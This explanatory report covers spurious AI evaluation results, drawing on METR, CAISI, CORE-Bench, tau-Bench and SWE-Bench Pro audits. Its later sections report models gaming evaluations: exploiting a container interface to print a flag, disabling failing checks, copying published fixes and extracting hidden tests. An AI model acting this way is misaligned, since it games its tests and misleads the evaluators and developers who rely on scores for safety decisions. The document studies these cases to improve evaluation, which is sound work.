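# Recognizing Spurious AI Evaluation Results: Expert Judgment and the Limits of Checklists

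## What is a spurious evaluation result?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, scores its attempts and reports how many passed. Developers, outside testers and governments use these scores to compare models and to judge whether a model is safe to release. Even a correctly counted score can mislead. Evaluators call a result spurious if, for example, the model fails a task it might have done because the software the task depends on crashed, or passes a task that is beyond it because it found the answer in a file.

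The simplest benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) are lists of questions with an answer key. Evaluators also test agents, which are models that use tools and act in steps to complete a task. Spurious results are more common and harder to trace in these tests because more parts can fail.

### How an agent evaluation runs

OpenAI (2024) tested its models o1-preview and o1-mini on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in computer security. The task is to find a secret string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system. The environment is everything the agent works with, which here means a container (an isolated package of software) running the vulnerable program, a network connection to it, and a Linux machine with security tools. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control loop that make the model work as an agent. It passes the instructions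 to the model, runs the commands that the model writes, returns the output and repeats, for up to 60 rounds in OpenAI's tests. A grader then decides pass or fail. To check a flag, the grader only has to compare two strings, but other tasks require a test program, a person or a second model. The transcript, or log, is the full record of the attempt, from the instructions to the last tool result.

The pass rate is the share of attempts that pass, and estimating it takes many attempts. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, runs each of its tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff first choose a scaffold and fix obvious problems on a small "dev set" of tasks, then launch about 1,000 runs on a separate test set. The runs should take a day, but staff have to restart when the infrastructure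 breaks or the tasks need fixing. Software and people flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several reviewers read the flagged runs and rescore some of them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

### Recorded outcome and true ability

A spurious failure is a recorded failure whose cause is something other than the model's lack of the ability being tested. A spurious success is a recorded pass that the model obtained without using that ability. Setting the recorded outcome against what the model can really do gives four cases:

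| | Model can do the task | Model cannot do the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded pass** | Score is right | Score is too high (the danger with a spurious success) |
| **Recorded failure** | Score is too low (the danger with a spurious failure) | Score is right |

The evaluator sees whether the model passed or failed and has to infer whether it has the ability being tested. A fault in the attempt removes its value as evidence but doesn't show whether the model can do the task. A model that copied a leaked answer might have solved the task without it, and a model whose environment crashed might have failed in a working one.

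In one of OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, a bug stopped the challenge container from starting, so the task was impossible as designed. The model scanned the network and found an exposed control interface for the containers on the host machine. It used this to start a new copy of the broken container with a command that printed the flag, then read the flag from the logs. The model got the correct flag without exploiting the vulnerability that the challenge was about, so the result doesn't show whether it could have exploited it.

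An agent may also be able to do a task only some of the time. METR found that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, its failures on that task are ordinary results and belong in the pass rate.

### METR's "spurious" and "real" failures

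The term comes from guidelines METR published in March 2024 on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance. METR wanted a score to reflect what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, since a thief might retrain stolen weights and users of a released model will try many prompts. No evaluator can make all those improvements before every test, so METR's shortcut was to do some basic elicitation, read the remaining failures, and treat each according to how easily someone could fix it.

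METR calls a bottleneck "spurious" if it has an easy fix that works on nearly any task and has nothing to do with underlying capability. METR's examples include a bug that cuts off the task instructions, an ethical refusal that a little retraining would remove, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. A "real" bottleneck has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. Even during the final test, the evaluator corrects spurious failures by rerunning the task, patching the run and letting it continue, or counting the run as a success, but does not correct real failures.

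METR uses the term "tradeoffs" for the difficult cases between real and spurious failures, where an easy correction exists for the task at hand but might do harm elsewhere. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Telling it to hurry would help on this task but hurt on others. METR lets evaluators either patch these failures at test time or try to fix them on the dev set and then count any that recur as real. Two careful teams could therefore both follow the guidelines and report different scores from the same runs.

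The distinctions between these categories are fine. METR lists abandoning a task with budget left as a spurious failure, but puts giving up too easily on a particular approach on its tradeoff list. Misjudging how much budget an approach will use counts as a real failure if the agent errs in both directions, while always erring in the same direction suggests a spurious one. A reviewer has to read more than one transcript to tell which it is. METR also classes a web page that the browsing tool displays wrongly as the agent's own underperformance if the only fix is special code for that page, even though it looks like a bug.

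METR proposed tests for one large group of failures, those of disposition, such as refusing or stopping early. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct the failure, GPT-4 should be able to learn to identify it, and it should recur in the same direction. If these tests are valid, recognizing such failures takes care and patience more than expertise. But METR had not yet run a full evaluation by this method or checked that its categories were natural clusters, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only."

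METR was stricter about throwing out successes than failures. It advised changing and rerunning a task because of a suspected spurious success only if the code had a clear bug or a new human trial showed that the task was much easier than first measured. METR worried that developers wanting their models to look harmless could game the results by calling inconvenient successes spurious. However, it acknowledges in the overview of its evaluation resources that a score will be too high if evaluators are lenient enough to treat real failures as spurious, and too low if they treat fixable failures as real.

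### The o1 evaluations of 2024

Within six months, what METR could conclude about an important model depended on the classification. METR received an early version of o1-preview on August 26, 2024, o1-mini two days later, and o1-preview itself on September 3. It stopped testing on September 9. In a basic scaffold, the models had trouble using tools and responding to feedback from the environment. After METR adapted the scaffold, the models performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model on METR's tasks.

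The result looked reassuring because nothing exceeded what was already public, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities" of either model in the time it had, according to OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the models. METR gave three reasons: the models reasoned and planned well, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits. METR included both the unremarkable score and the lack of an upper bound in its one-sentence summary of the work.

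In December 2024, METR reported results for a checkpoint of o1 (a saved version of the model) earlier than the one OpenAI released. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by thezvi, quotes METR's contribution to the system card. With a tailored scaffold, the checkpoint did about as well as people who had two hours per task, but likely spurious failures, including incorrect use of the tools provided, still made up "around 70% of all observed failures." The September system card has no such percentage for o1-preview. METR lacked information about the tool formats used in the model's training, which may explain some of the tool errors.

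According to thezvi, removing even some of those failures would be a big leap, and evaluators had produced a lower bound on capability when a safety decision needs an upper bound. The second point seems right. The first depends on how fixable the failures were, and METR's tailoring had already raised performance without eliminating them. Calling the failures "likely spurious" was a judgment about their cause, made before anyone had shown that a fix would work.

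### What an uncertain score can support

Such judgments can change a score. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 attempts. A reviewer reads all the transcripts and finds that 5 of the passes used leaked answers, 12 of the failures were refusals, and a broken environment caused 8 other failures. Excluding these leaves 75 sound attempts, of which 35 passed, so the pass rate rises from 40% to about 47%.

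| Treatment of the 25 faulty attempts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as recorded | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Discard them | 35 of 75 | 47% |
| Count them all as failures | 35 of 100 | 35% |
| Count them all as passes | 60 of 100 | 60% |

The last two rows show the limits of the model's true result on these 100 attempts, which is 35% if it would have failed all 25 faulty attempts in a sound test and 60% if it would have passed them all. The 47% is a fair estimate only if the model would have passed the faulty attempts at the same rate as the others. That may well be false, because refusals could be concentrated on tasks that look dangerous, and environments could break most often on the elaborate tasks that are also the hardest.

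The width of the range is the share of faulty attempts, here 25 points. Running another thousand attempts with the same faults would reduce the sampling error but leave the range as wide as before. Repairing the environment and rerunning the 8 broken attempts would narrow the range. If 4 of them passed, it would run from 39% to 56%.

The result also depends on which transcripts the reviewer reads. Someone who read only the failures would discard 20 of them, miss the leaked answers, and report 40 of 80, or 50%. METR flagged this bias in its own work in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and an agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. After reading many failed runs, METR excluded 7 faulty tasks, which raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes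 to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased because it had not scrutinized the successful runs as closely. The increase was small compared with the statistical uncertainty, which ranged from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and it did not change METR's view of the risk.

By June 2026, cheating had become frequent enough to make one model's measured time horizon unreliable. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. Counting them as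 successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

Such ranges matter because decisions depend on them. In a draft protocol from March 2024, METR proposed using a capability score to set thresholds for whether a developer may safely keep a model's weights, use the model internally, deploy it, or build a more powerful successor. Suppose the threshold for extra safeguards in the invented example were 50%. The recorded score and the score on sound attempts would both fall below it, but the top of the range would not. A developer who relied on either score might release a model without the safeguards it needed, but always acting on the top of the range would sometimes delay a harmless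 model because a server had crashed.

The same protocol reflects a disagreement that runs through this subject, over how much to rely on written rules and how much on trained judgment. METR wanted an evaluation that would depend "as little as possible on subjective judgment calls" and that an outsider could audit. It also wanted someone to read the transcript of every run that fell short of full marks and work out why the agent had failed, though it thought later versions might partly automate such checks. The case for a written rule is that a developer can commit to it in advance, an auditor can verify that the developer followed it, and nobody can quietly change it to get a convenient score. The case for trained judgment is that the same behavior can be a bug in one run and a limitation in another, and that a rule covers only the faults its writers thought of. Some faults are probably easier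 to write rules for than others. A crashed server, for example, should be easier than an agent that gives up too soon. Deciding how far rules could replace an experienced reader requires evidence about which faults each catches and how often each is wrong.

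## How do broken environments and faulty graders distort a score?

A crashed server and a wrong answer key can both cause a capable model's attempt to be recorded as a failure, but they leave evidence in different places. A fault in the environment affects the attempt itself, so the transcript usually contains an error message, a nonsensical tool result, or an abrupt stop. A fault in the grader takes effect after the agent has finished, so the transcript shows competent work with a failing mark, and a reader has to compare the work with the grader's rule to see the problem.

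### Faults in the environment

The simplest fault is missing software. Transluce, an AI research lab, raised performance on a computer-security benchmark by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default scaffold lacked, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In a transcript, this fault shows up as an import error, a message that Python can't find the requested package. The same message will appear in attempts by different models, whereas models' own mistakes tend to differ.

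Kirgis and colleagues also report that tool errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. These failures aren't necessarily spurious, because a model also gets an error when it misuses a working tool. An error early in a transcript may also not have caused the final failure. For example, an agent with network access might install a missing package itself and then fail for another reason.

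Timeouts are harder to judge. Most agent runs have a limit on time, steps, cost or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and a run that reaches the limit stops partway, often without submitting an answer. If many runs end this way, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large gain in accuracy. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of cyberattack tasks in which each tenfold increase in the number of tokens used, up to 50 million, added about the same amount to the score. An evaluator who stopped those runs earlier would have measured less ability.

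Attempts can also interfere with each other. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that leftover files, cached data or exhausted memory can make several attempts fail together. A reviewer who suspects this can check whether unrelated tasks failed on the same machine at about the same time. Ten failures with a shared cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so error bars that treat the attempts as independent will be too narrow.

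Benchmarks that depend on the live internet become less reliable as websites change. Kirgis and colleagues report that more than half of the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, changed within a single year. When a link dies, the transcript shows a "not found" error, and later models can't pass a task that earlier models passed. A changed page is harder to notice, because an agent may correctly report today's price and be marked wrong because the grader still expects last year's.

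When a simulated user makes a mistake, it produces no error message. In τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra, the agent acts as a customer service representative and a second model plays the customer. Kirgis and colleagues found one task where the simulated customer cancelled a booking instead of requesting a travel certificate, and another where it confused the direction of a flight. An agent that does what such a customer asks will fail, because the grader checks for the outcome of the intended conversation. To spot this, a reviewer has to compare the customer's messages with the customer's instructions, which the agent never sees.

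Such a fault may also affect some attempts and not others, which matters when a benchmark requires repeated success. Suppose an agent would always succeed if the simulated customer were reliable, but the customer goes off script in one conversation out of ten, causing the agent to fail. The agent passes 90% of single attempts but passes five in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

### Graders that are too strict or too lenient

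Stanford (2025) describes a benchmark whose grader accepted "$5" but marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong. Agent benchmarks have similar problems. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found that an agent could fail because the instructions didn't say where to save a script, while the tests checked only one location. In such cases, a person reading the transcript would accept the answer that the grader rejected.

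In the scores, the usual sign of a broken task is that no model passes it. Anthropic advises that if a frontier model never passes a task in many attempts, such as 100, the task is most often broken. This is a good reason to read the transcripts, but it doesn't prove the task is broken. METR's GPT-5 agent always failed about a third of the tasks in one range of lengths, and a benchmark needs some tasks that are too hard for current models to measure later ones.

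A grader can also contradict the instructions. METR found several tasks in its time-horizon suite where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required the agent to exceed it. As Anthropic points out, this penalized models such as Claude for following the instructions and rewarded models that ignored the stated goal. A group of failed runs that ended exactly on target would be a sign of this mismatch. It may be the HCAST scoring bug that Kirgis and colleagues say led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. HCAST is one of the collections from which METR draws its tasks.

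A lenient grader produces spurious successes. Sayash Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) mentions, for example, that τ-Bench counted empty responses as successful. The transcript of a run that passes this way contains little or no work.

Even when the environment and the grader both work, the analysis can introduce an error that reading transcripts would not reveal. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a setting that limits how closely a statistical curve follows the data. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

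### The rescoring of CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers by setting up and running their code on their data, then answering questions about the results. Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton include the benchmark in their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models on a common scaffold. In late November 2025 they reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with their scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told them that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and that some of the grading was wrong. Kapoor's team spent three days checking and agreed.

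The main grading fault came from a sensible allowance for variation between runs. Some code gives slightly different results each time, so the Princeton team ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to cover most further runs. The range narrows as the three results get closer together. If they are identical, it shrinks to a single point, and the grader rejects an answer that differs only by rounding. In Anthropic's example, the correct answer was recorded as 96.124991…, and the grader rejected 96.12.

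Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one of several valid readings. Anthropic adds that some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. The Princeton team checked Opus 4.5's answers on eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. The team removed a ninth task because the paper's code downloaded a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

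Kapoor gives the scores before and after these corrections, along with results for three other models. The leaderboard's page on *Claude Code* gives the exact figure for Opus 4.1 with that scaffold.

| Model | CORE-Agent, original grading | Claude Code, original grading | Claude Code, corrected grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | – |
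| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | – |

Anthropic gives only the first and last figures for Opus 4.5. It describes the faults in grading and tasks at some length but mentions the "less constrained scaffold" in half a sentence, so a reader could easily credit the corrections with the whole 53-point rise. Kapoor's middle figure shows that the scaffold accounts for 36 points and the corrections for 17. Kirgis and colleagues, including Kapoor, attribute the 17 points to overly strict numeric intervals alone, but by Kapoor's own account the ambiguous tasks and the removed task also contributed.

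The 17-point gain also depends on the order of the changes, since it measures the corrections' effect on answers produced with Claude Code. With CORE-Agent the gain might well have been smaller, because an agent that never gets the code to run has no nearly correct answer for a strict grader to reject. Kapoor says that when the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20% and few of the grading problems were apparent. Stronger agents reached more of the answers and sometimes used valid methods that the team hadn't expected. A grader that worked well on earlier models may therefore fail on stronger ones.

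It is less clear that CORE-Agent was faulty. Opus 4.1 did better with it than with Claude Code, which would be odd if CORE-Agent were simply broken. Kapoor was unsure of the cause and suggested that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models hindered stronger ones. In either case, the 42% was a poor estimate of what Opus 4.5 could do. The 95% is also hard to compare with the other scores in the table, because the team rechecked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, while the other scores come from the automatic grader.

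### The same error, as a fault and as part of the task

After the corrections, Opus 4.5 still failed two tasks because it couldn't sort out package dependencies and identify the relevant results. Kapoor left these as failures, which seems right because getting someone else's code to run is a large part of what CORE-Bench tests. In the benchmark that Transluce repaired, a missing package was an obstacle unrelated to skill at computer security. The same import error could appear in transcripts from both benchmarks, and a program that searched for the message would treat the two cases alike.

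Limits on tokens raise the same problem. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a tight limit makes a score invalid if the benchmark claims to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, since the agent might have succeeded with more tokens. If the benchmark claims only to measure a particular model, scaffold and budget, the limit is part of the test, though the result may not apply to anyone with a different budget. They take a similar view of web agents stopped by CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. An agent will meet CAPTCHAs in real use, so these failures help show how useful it would be.

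An evaluator therefore has to decide what the score is supposed to measure before deciding whether an error is a fault. Anthropic suggests two tests. Two experts in the subject should be able to pass the task themselves and independently reach the same verdict on an attempt, and the task should come with a reference solution that passes every grader. Both are worth doing, but CORE-Bench shows how they can fall short. Its builders checked every paper's results by hand, but one dataset later disappeared. Also, when a reference solution passes, that shows only that the grader accepts one good answer, and most of the trouble on CORE-Bench came from good answers its builders hadn't foreseen.

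### Suspicious patterns in τ-Bench Airline

Carlini found the CORE-Bench errors by looking closely at one model's results, whereas Kirgis and colleagues began with patterns across 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively more often. The second pattern is suspicious because a stronger agent is more likely to follow the airline's written policy exactly, and will then fail if the answer key contradicts that policy.

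The researchers used these cases to write a rubric and had two language models apply it to the transcripts. The models saw the instructions, the agent's work and the expected answer, and judged whether the agent deserved to pass. The researchers then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50.

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the airline's policy | 9 | The key expects a cancellation that the policy forbids |
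| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The instructions don't specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grader has an error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

The study's main measure was the probability that an agent passes all five attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks and the 13 models. It was 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% on the 25 remaining tasks. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half.

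The evidence for the faults is strong. Many are concrete errors that anyone can confirm, such as a date of birth that differs between the answer key and the database. After finishing their own review, the researchers discovered a separate manual review at Amazon that had flagged 24 tasks, including 20 that they had also flagged.

The conclusion about capability is weaker, because dropping tasks also changes the mix of difficulty. The two halves of the benchmark are equal in size, so if agents scored 20.8% overall and 40.0% on the sound half, they must have scored about 1.6% on the faulty half. Nobody knows what they would have scored on those 25 faulty tasks in working order. The result for the full benchmark could have been anywhere from 20%, if they had failed them all, to 70%, if they had passed them all. It would have been 40% only if the repaired tasks were as hard as the others.

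The search was also biased toward a higher score because it started partly from tasks with very low pass rates. Removing those tasks raises the average whatever the reason for the failures. The rubric also covered only failed runs, which introduces the same bias METR acknowledged in its review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Wrong answer keys

Even multiple-choice benchmarks, which have no environment to break, can have wrong answer keys. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used set of academic questions that students helped collect from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports that some of its errors are simple copying mistakes, such as listing C when the source gives B. That project had experts review part of the benchmark and published the results as MMLU-Redux.

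On December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint in which they used agreement among models to find more errors in MMLU's answer key. They ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions (EconoTimes, *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions*, 2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other six remain unresolved. MMLU-Redux had already accounted for 34 of the disputes, so 29 of the errors were new.

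One question was how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects American net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the standard textbook answer, because the purchase adds exactly as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

At least 91% of the flags were right, but the method missed 51 (60%) of the 85 answer keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, because the models unanimously opposed only the other 34. A single model can break the agreement by making its own mistake or by having memorized the wrong key.

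Agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this on MMStar, a test of questions about images. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of questions. Some of this overlap could come from wrong keys, but a human needs to check the 8.9% of questions on which every model's answer differed from the key before anyone changes it.

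On hard questions, agreement among models can be very weak evidence that an answer is correct. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight model answers all agreed. On three benchmarks, between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on MedXpertQA, which is written for experts, 79% were. Yue and Vance's high success rate is probably due in large part to MMLU being easy for current models, so when all 12 models disagree with an answer key, the key is more likely to be wrong than the models are.

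Correcting answer keys often changes models' scores more than their ranking. In the MMLU study, the models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63 questions with wrong keys, so correcting those 61 keys would raise all 12 models' scores by the same 1.1 percentage points. *From Small to Large* (2026) found nearly the same on medical questions. The study removed 125 questions that an auditing model had flagged and a second reviewer had also rejected, despite instructions to defend the key. This raised each of 12 models' scores by two to three points and changed their order only by separating two that had been tied.

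Faults don't always affect models equally. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a benchmark on which revising faulty questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place, so someone choosing a model by the original scores would have passed over one of the best. Such changes can happen when models' scores are close together, or when a grader rejects a style of answer that one model tends to use.

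## When does a pass fail to show ability?

A pass can be spurious in four ways. The agent may remember the answer from training, find it during the test, satisfy the grader without doing the task, or guess. An evaluator who prevents one of these can easily miss the others.

### Remembering, finding, gaming and guessing

A model that has memorized an answer produces it without doing the work the task requires. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where one task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Hidden tests check that each part stays within a certain vocal range. The instructions don't include these ranges, but Kimi K3.1 Pro stated all four when the researchers asked it to list its instructions. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden requirements in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier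 Kimi K3. A strong model might guess some of these, since vocal ranges are textbook knowledge. But in an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, the model kept following a hidden rule after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as guessing.

An answer found during the test usually appears in a tool result before the agent submits it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a CORE-Bench task in which the agent had to run three scripts and read two labels off the resulting plot. GPT-5.4 opened the plotting script, found the labels in the code, and answered without running anything.

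In grader gaming, the agent's work passes the check but doesn't do the task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that OpenAI's o4-mini had disabled a check that was failing because of a bug. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, separate gaming from contamination by asking whether the agent's action changed what it knew about the answer or only how the scorer treated that answer. The two also need different remedies, since cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up a fix but not from disabling a check.

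A model can pass by guessing when a question has few plausible answers. Mohl and colleagues found models answering CORE-Bench questions with a likely color or axis label, or reporting a p-value (a measure of statistical significance) as "<0.05" without completing the task. If the answer is a single digit, a blind guess passes one time in ten. If the model gets five attempts and only one has to pass, the chance rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

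On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. A score of 40% therefore corresponds to knowing only 20% of the answers. This estimate assumes the model guesses at random, so it is too high if the model can rule out some options.

### CAISI's search of its own logs

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates AI models for the US government. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on its search for cheating in its old agent transcripts. They count a solution as cheating if it invalidates the measurement by exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice. An agent can therefore cheat without breaking a stated rule, which matters because CAISI had not told models working on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges,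 to avoid looking up solutions online.

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a scanner, described in its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three language models read each transcript along with the original score, the intended solution, and a rubric with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each model rated its confidence in any flag from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported the cases that averaged at least 5. People then confirmed every reported case in which cheating had led to a pass.

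Human reviewers also helped develop the scanner. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, early versions deliberately flagged too much, such as any internet search, because reviewers could discard false alarms but would never see the cases it missed. They used the flagged cases to refine the rubric, and rewrote unclear rules when the three models disagreed. Giving the scanner the intended solutions made it much more reliable on capture-the-flag challenges, where designers hide flags in so many ways that a legitimate solution can look suspicious.

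The search covered Cybench and two other benchmarks. Agents try to fix real past bugs in open-source software in SWE-bench Verified, and to exploit known vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Transcripts with a successful case |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
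| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that worked only for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Disabled the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

These percentages are lower bounds because the scanner may have missed cases. They also average over models that behaved differently. All the disabled checks and test-specific code came from o4-mini, which passed 5 of 498 tasks this way, or 1%. On Cybench, only GPT-5 (three cases) and o3 (one case) succeeded by finding a solution online. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that fixing those tasks would remove much of the problem.

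Attempts to pass without solving the task were much more common than successes. Every model in the Cybench results tried to guess a flag on at least one task, but no guess succeeded. Some models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the grader restores those files before it runs them. A failed attempt doesn't inflate the score, so an evaluator who counts suspicious actions will overestimate the number of spurious successes.

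CAISI responded by taking its coding evaluations offline and limiting internet access in its security evaluations to installing packages and visiting approved sites. It also rewrote its CVE-Bench rules, which had forbidden agents to use anything beyond the materials provided, even though CAISI thought they could reasonably download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. The new rules allow this but forbid looking up published analyses or attack code, and they require the agent to use the specified vulnerability. The scanner also raised fewer false alarms when the transcripts included the clearer rules.

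### Passes that the model could have earned

CAISI's low rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier. In June 2026, Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, found far more copying on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* had recommended that benchmark in February 2026 to replace SWE-bench Verified, which was contaminated. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the audit, in which an agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The agent saw each task and the full transcript but not whether the attempt had passed. In 57% of attempts, the model found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it extracted the fix from the repository's stored history. Among the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

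Cursor reran the benchmark after removing the repository history and blocking internet access except for package downloads. The score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%, so most of it did not depend on having that access.

Retrieved passes accounted for 63% of the 87.1% score, or about 55 points, and other passes accounted for the remaining 32. If the model could not have solved any of the retrieved tasks without looking up the fix, its sealed score should have been about 32%. It was 41 points higher, so the model apparently solved about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up.

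That estimate assumes the model did equally well on the remaining tasks in both runs. Some of the 41 points could have come from tasks it failed the first time, but those tasks make up only 13 points. Even if the model had solved all of them and repeated every pass it had earned without retrieval, 28 points would remain, which is half of the retrieved passes. The model could therefore pass at least half of the tasks where it retrieved the fix without access to it, provided the auditing agent classified the transcripts correctly. Jain gives no error rate for the agent.

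*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%). It failed the other 114, although some of those failures may be due to chance.

A tainted pass therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. If Cursor had counted every retrieved pass as a failure, as METR does with cheating, Opus 4.8 would have scored 32%, much further from the sealed result than the original 87.1%. Counting cheating as failure may be a good way to discourage it, but here it would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

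The sealed score has its own weaknesses. Jain calls the network restrictions "best-effort," and sealing cannot remove what a model memorized in training. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose maintainers had removed a protected solution from the repository's history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. An agent found the copy in one of seven fresh attempts. Sealing can also make a score too low, because it takes away online documentation that a programmer would normally use.

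Access to answers can also distort comparisons between models. Restricting that access lowered the SWE-Bench Pro score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, by 20.7 points, but lowered the older Opus 4.6's score by less than one point. With the restriction, Opus 4.8's lead over Composer grew from 12 points to 19. Jain concludes that newer models cheat far more, though GPT models showed a smaller effect.

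Later results complicate this trend. Luo and colleagues confirmed cheating on 24% of a matched set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Claude Fable 5. They confirmed it on only 11% of the tasks compared for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. The test setups differed in what agents could access, so the lower rates may reflect better-sealed environments as much as changed behavior. The rates also cover only tasks that a model passed, so they leave out tasks where a model stopped copying and then failed. Fable 5.1 had no pass on 12 of the 36 tasks in the matched set on which Fable 5 had cheated.

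### Tests for contamination in training

Sealing the environment doesn't help if the model learned the answers in training. Outside evaluators can rarely inspect the training data, so they have to infer from the model's behavior whether it had seen the answers.

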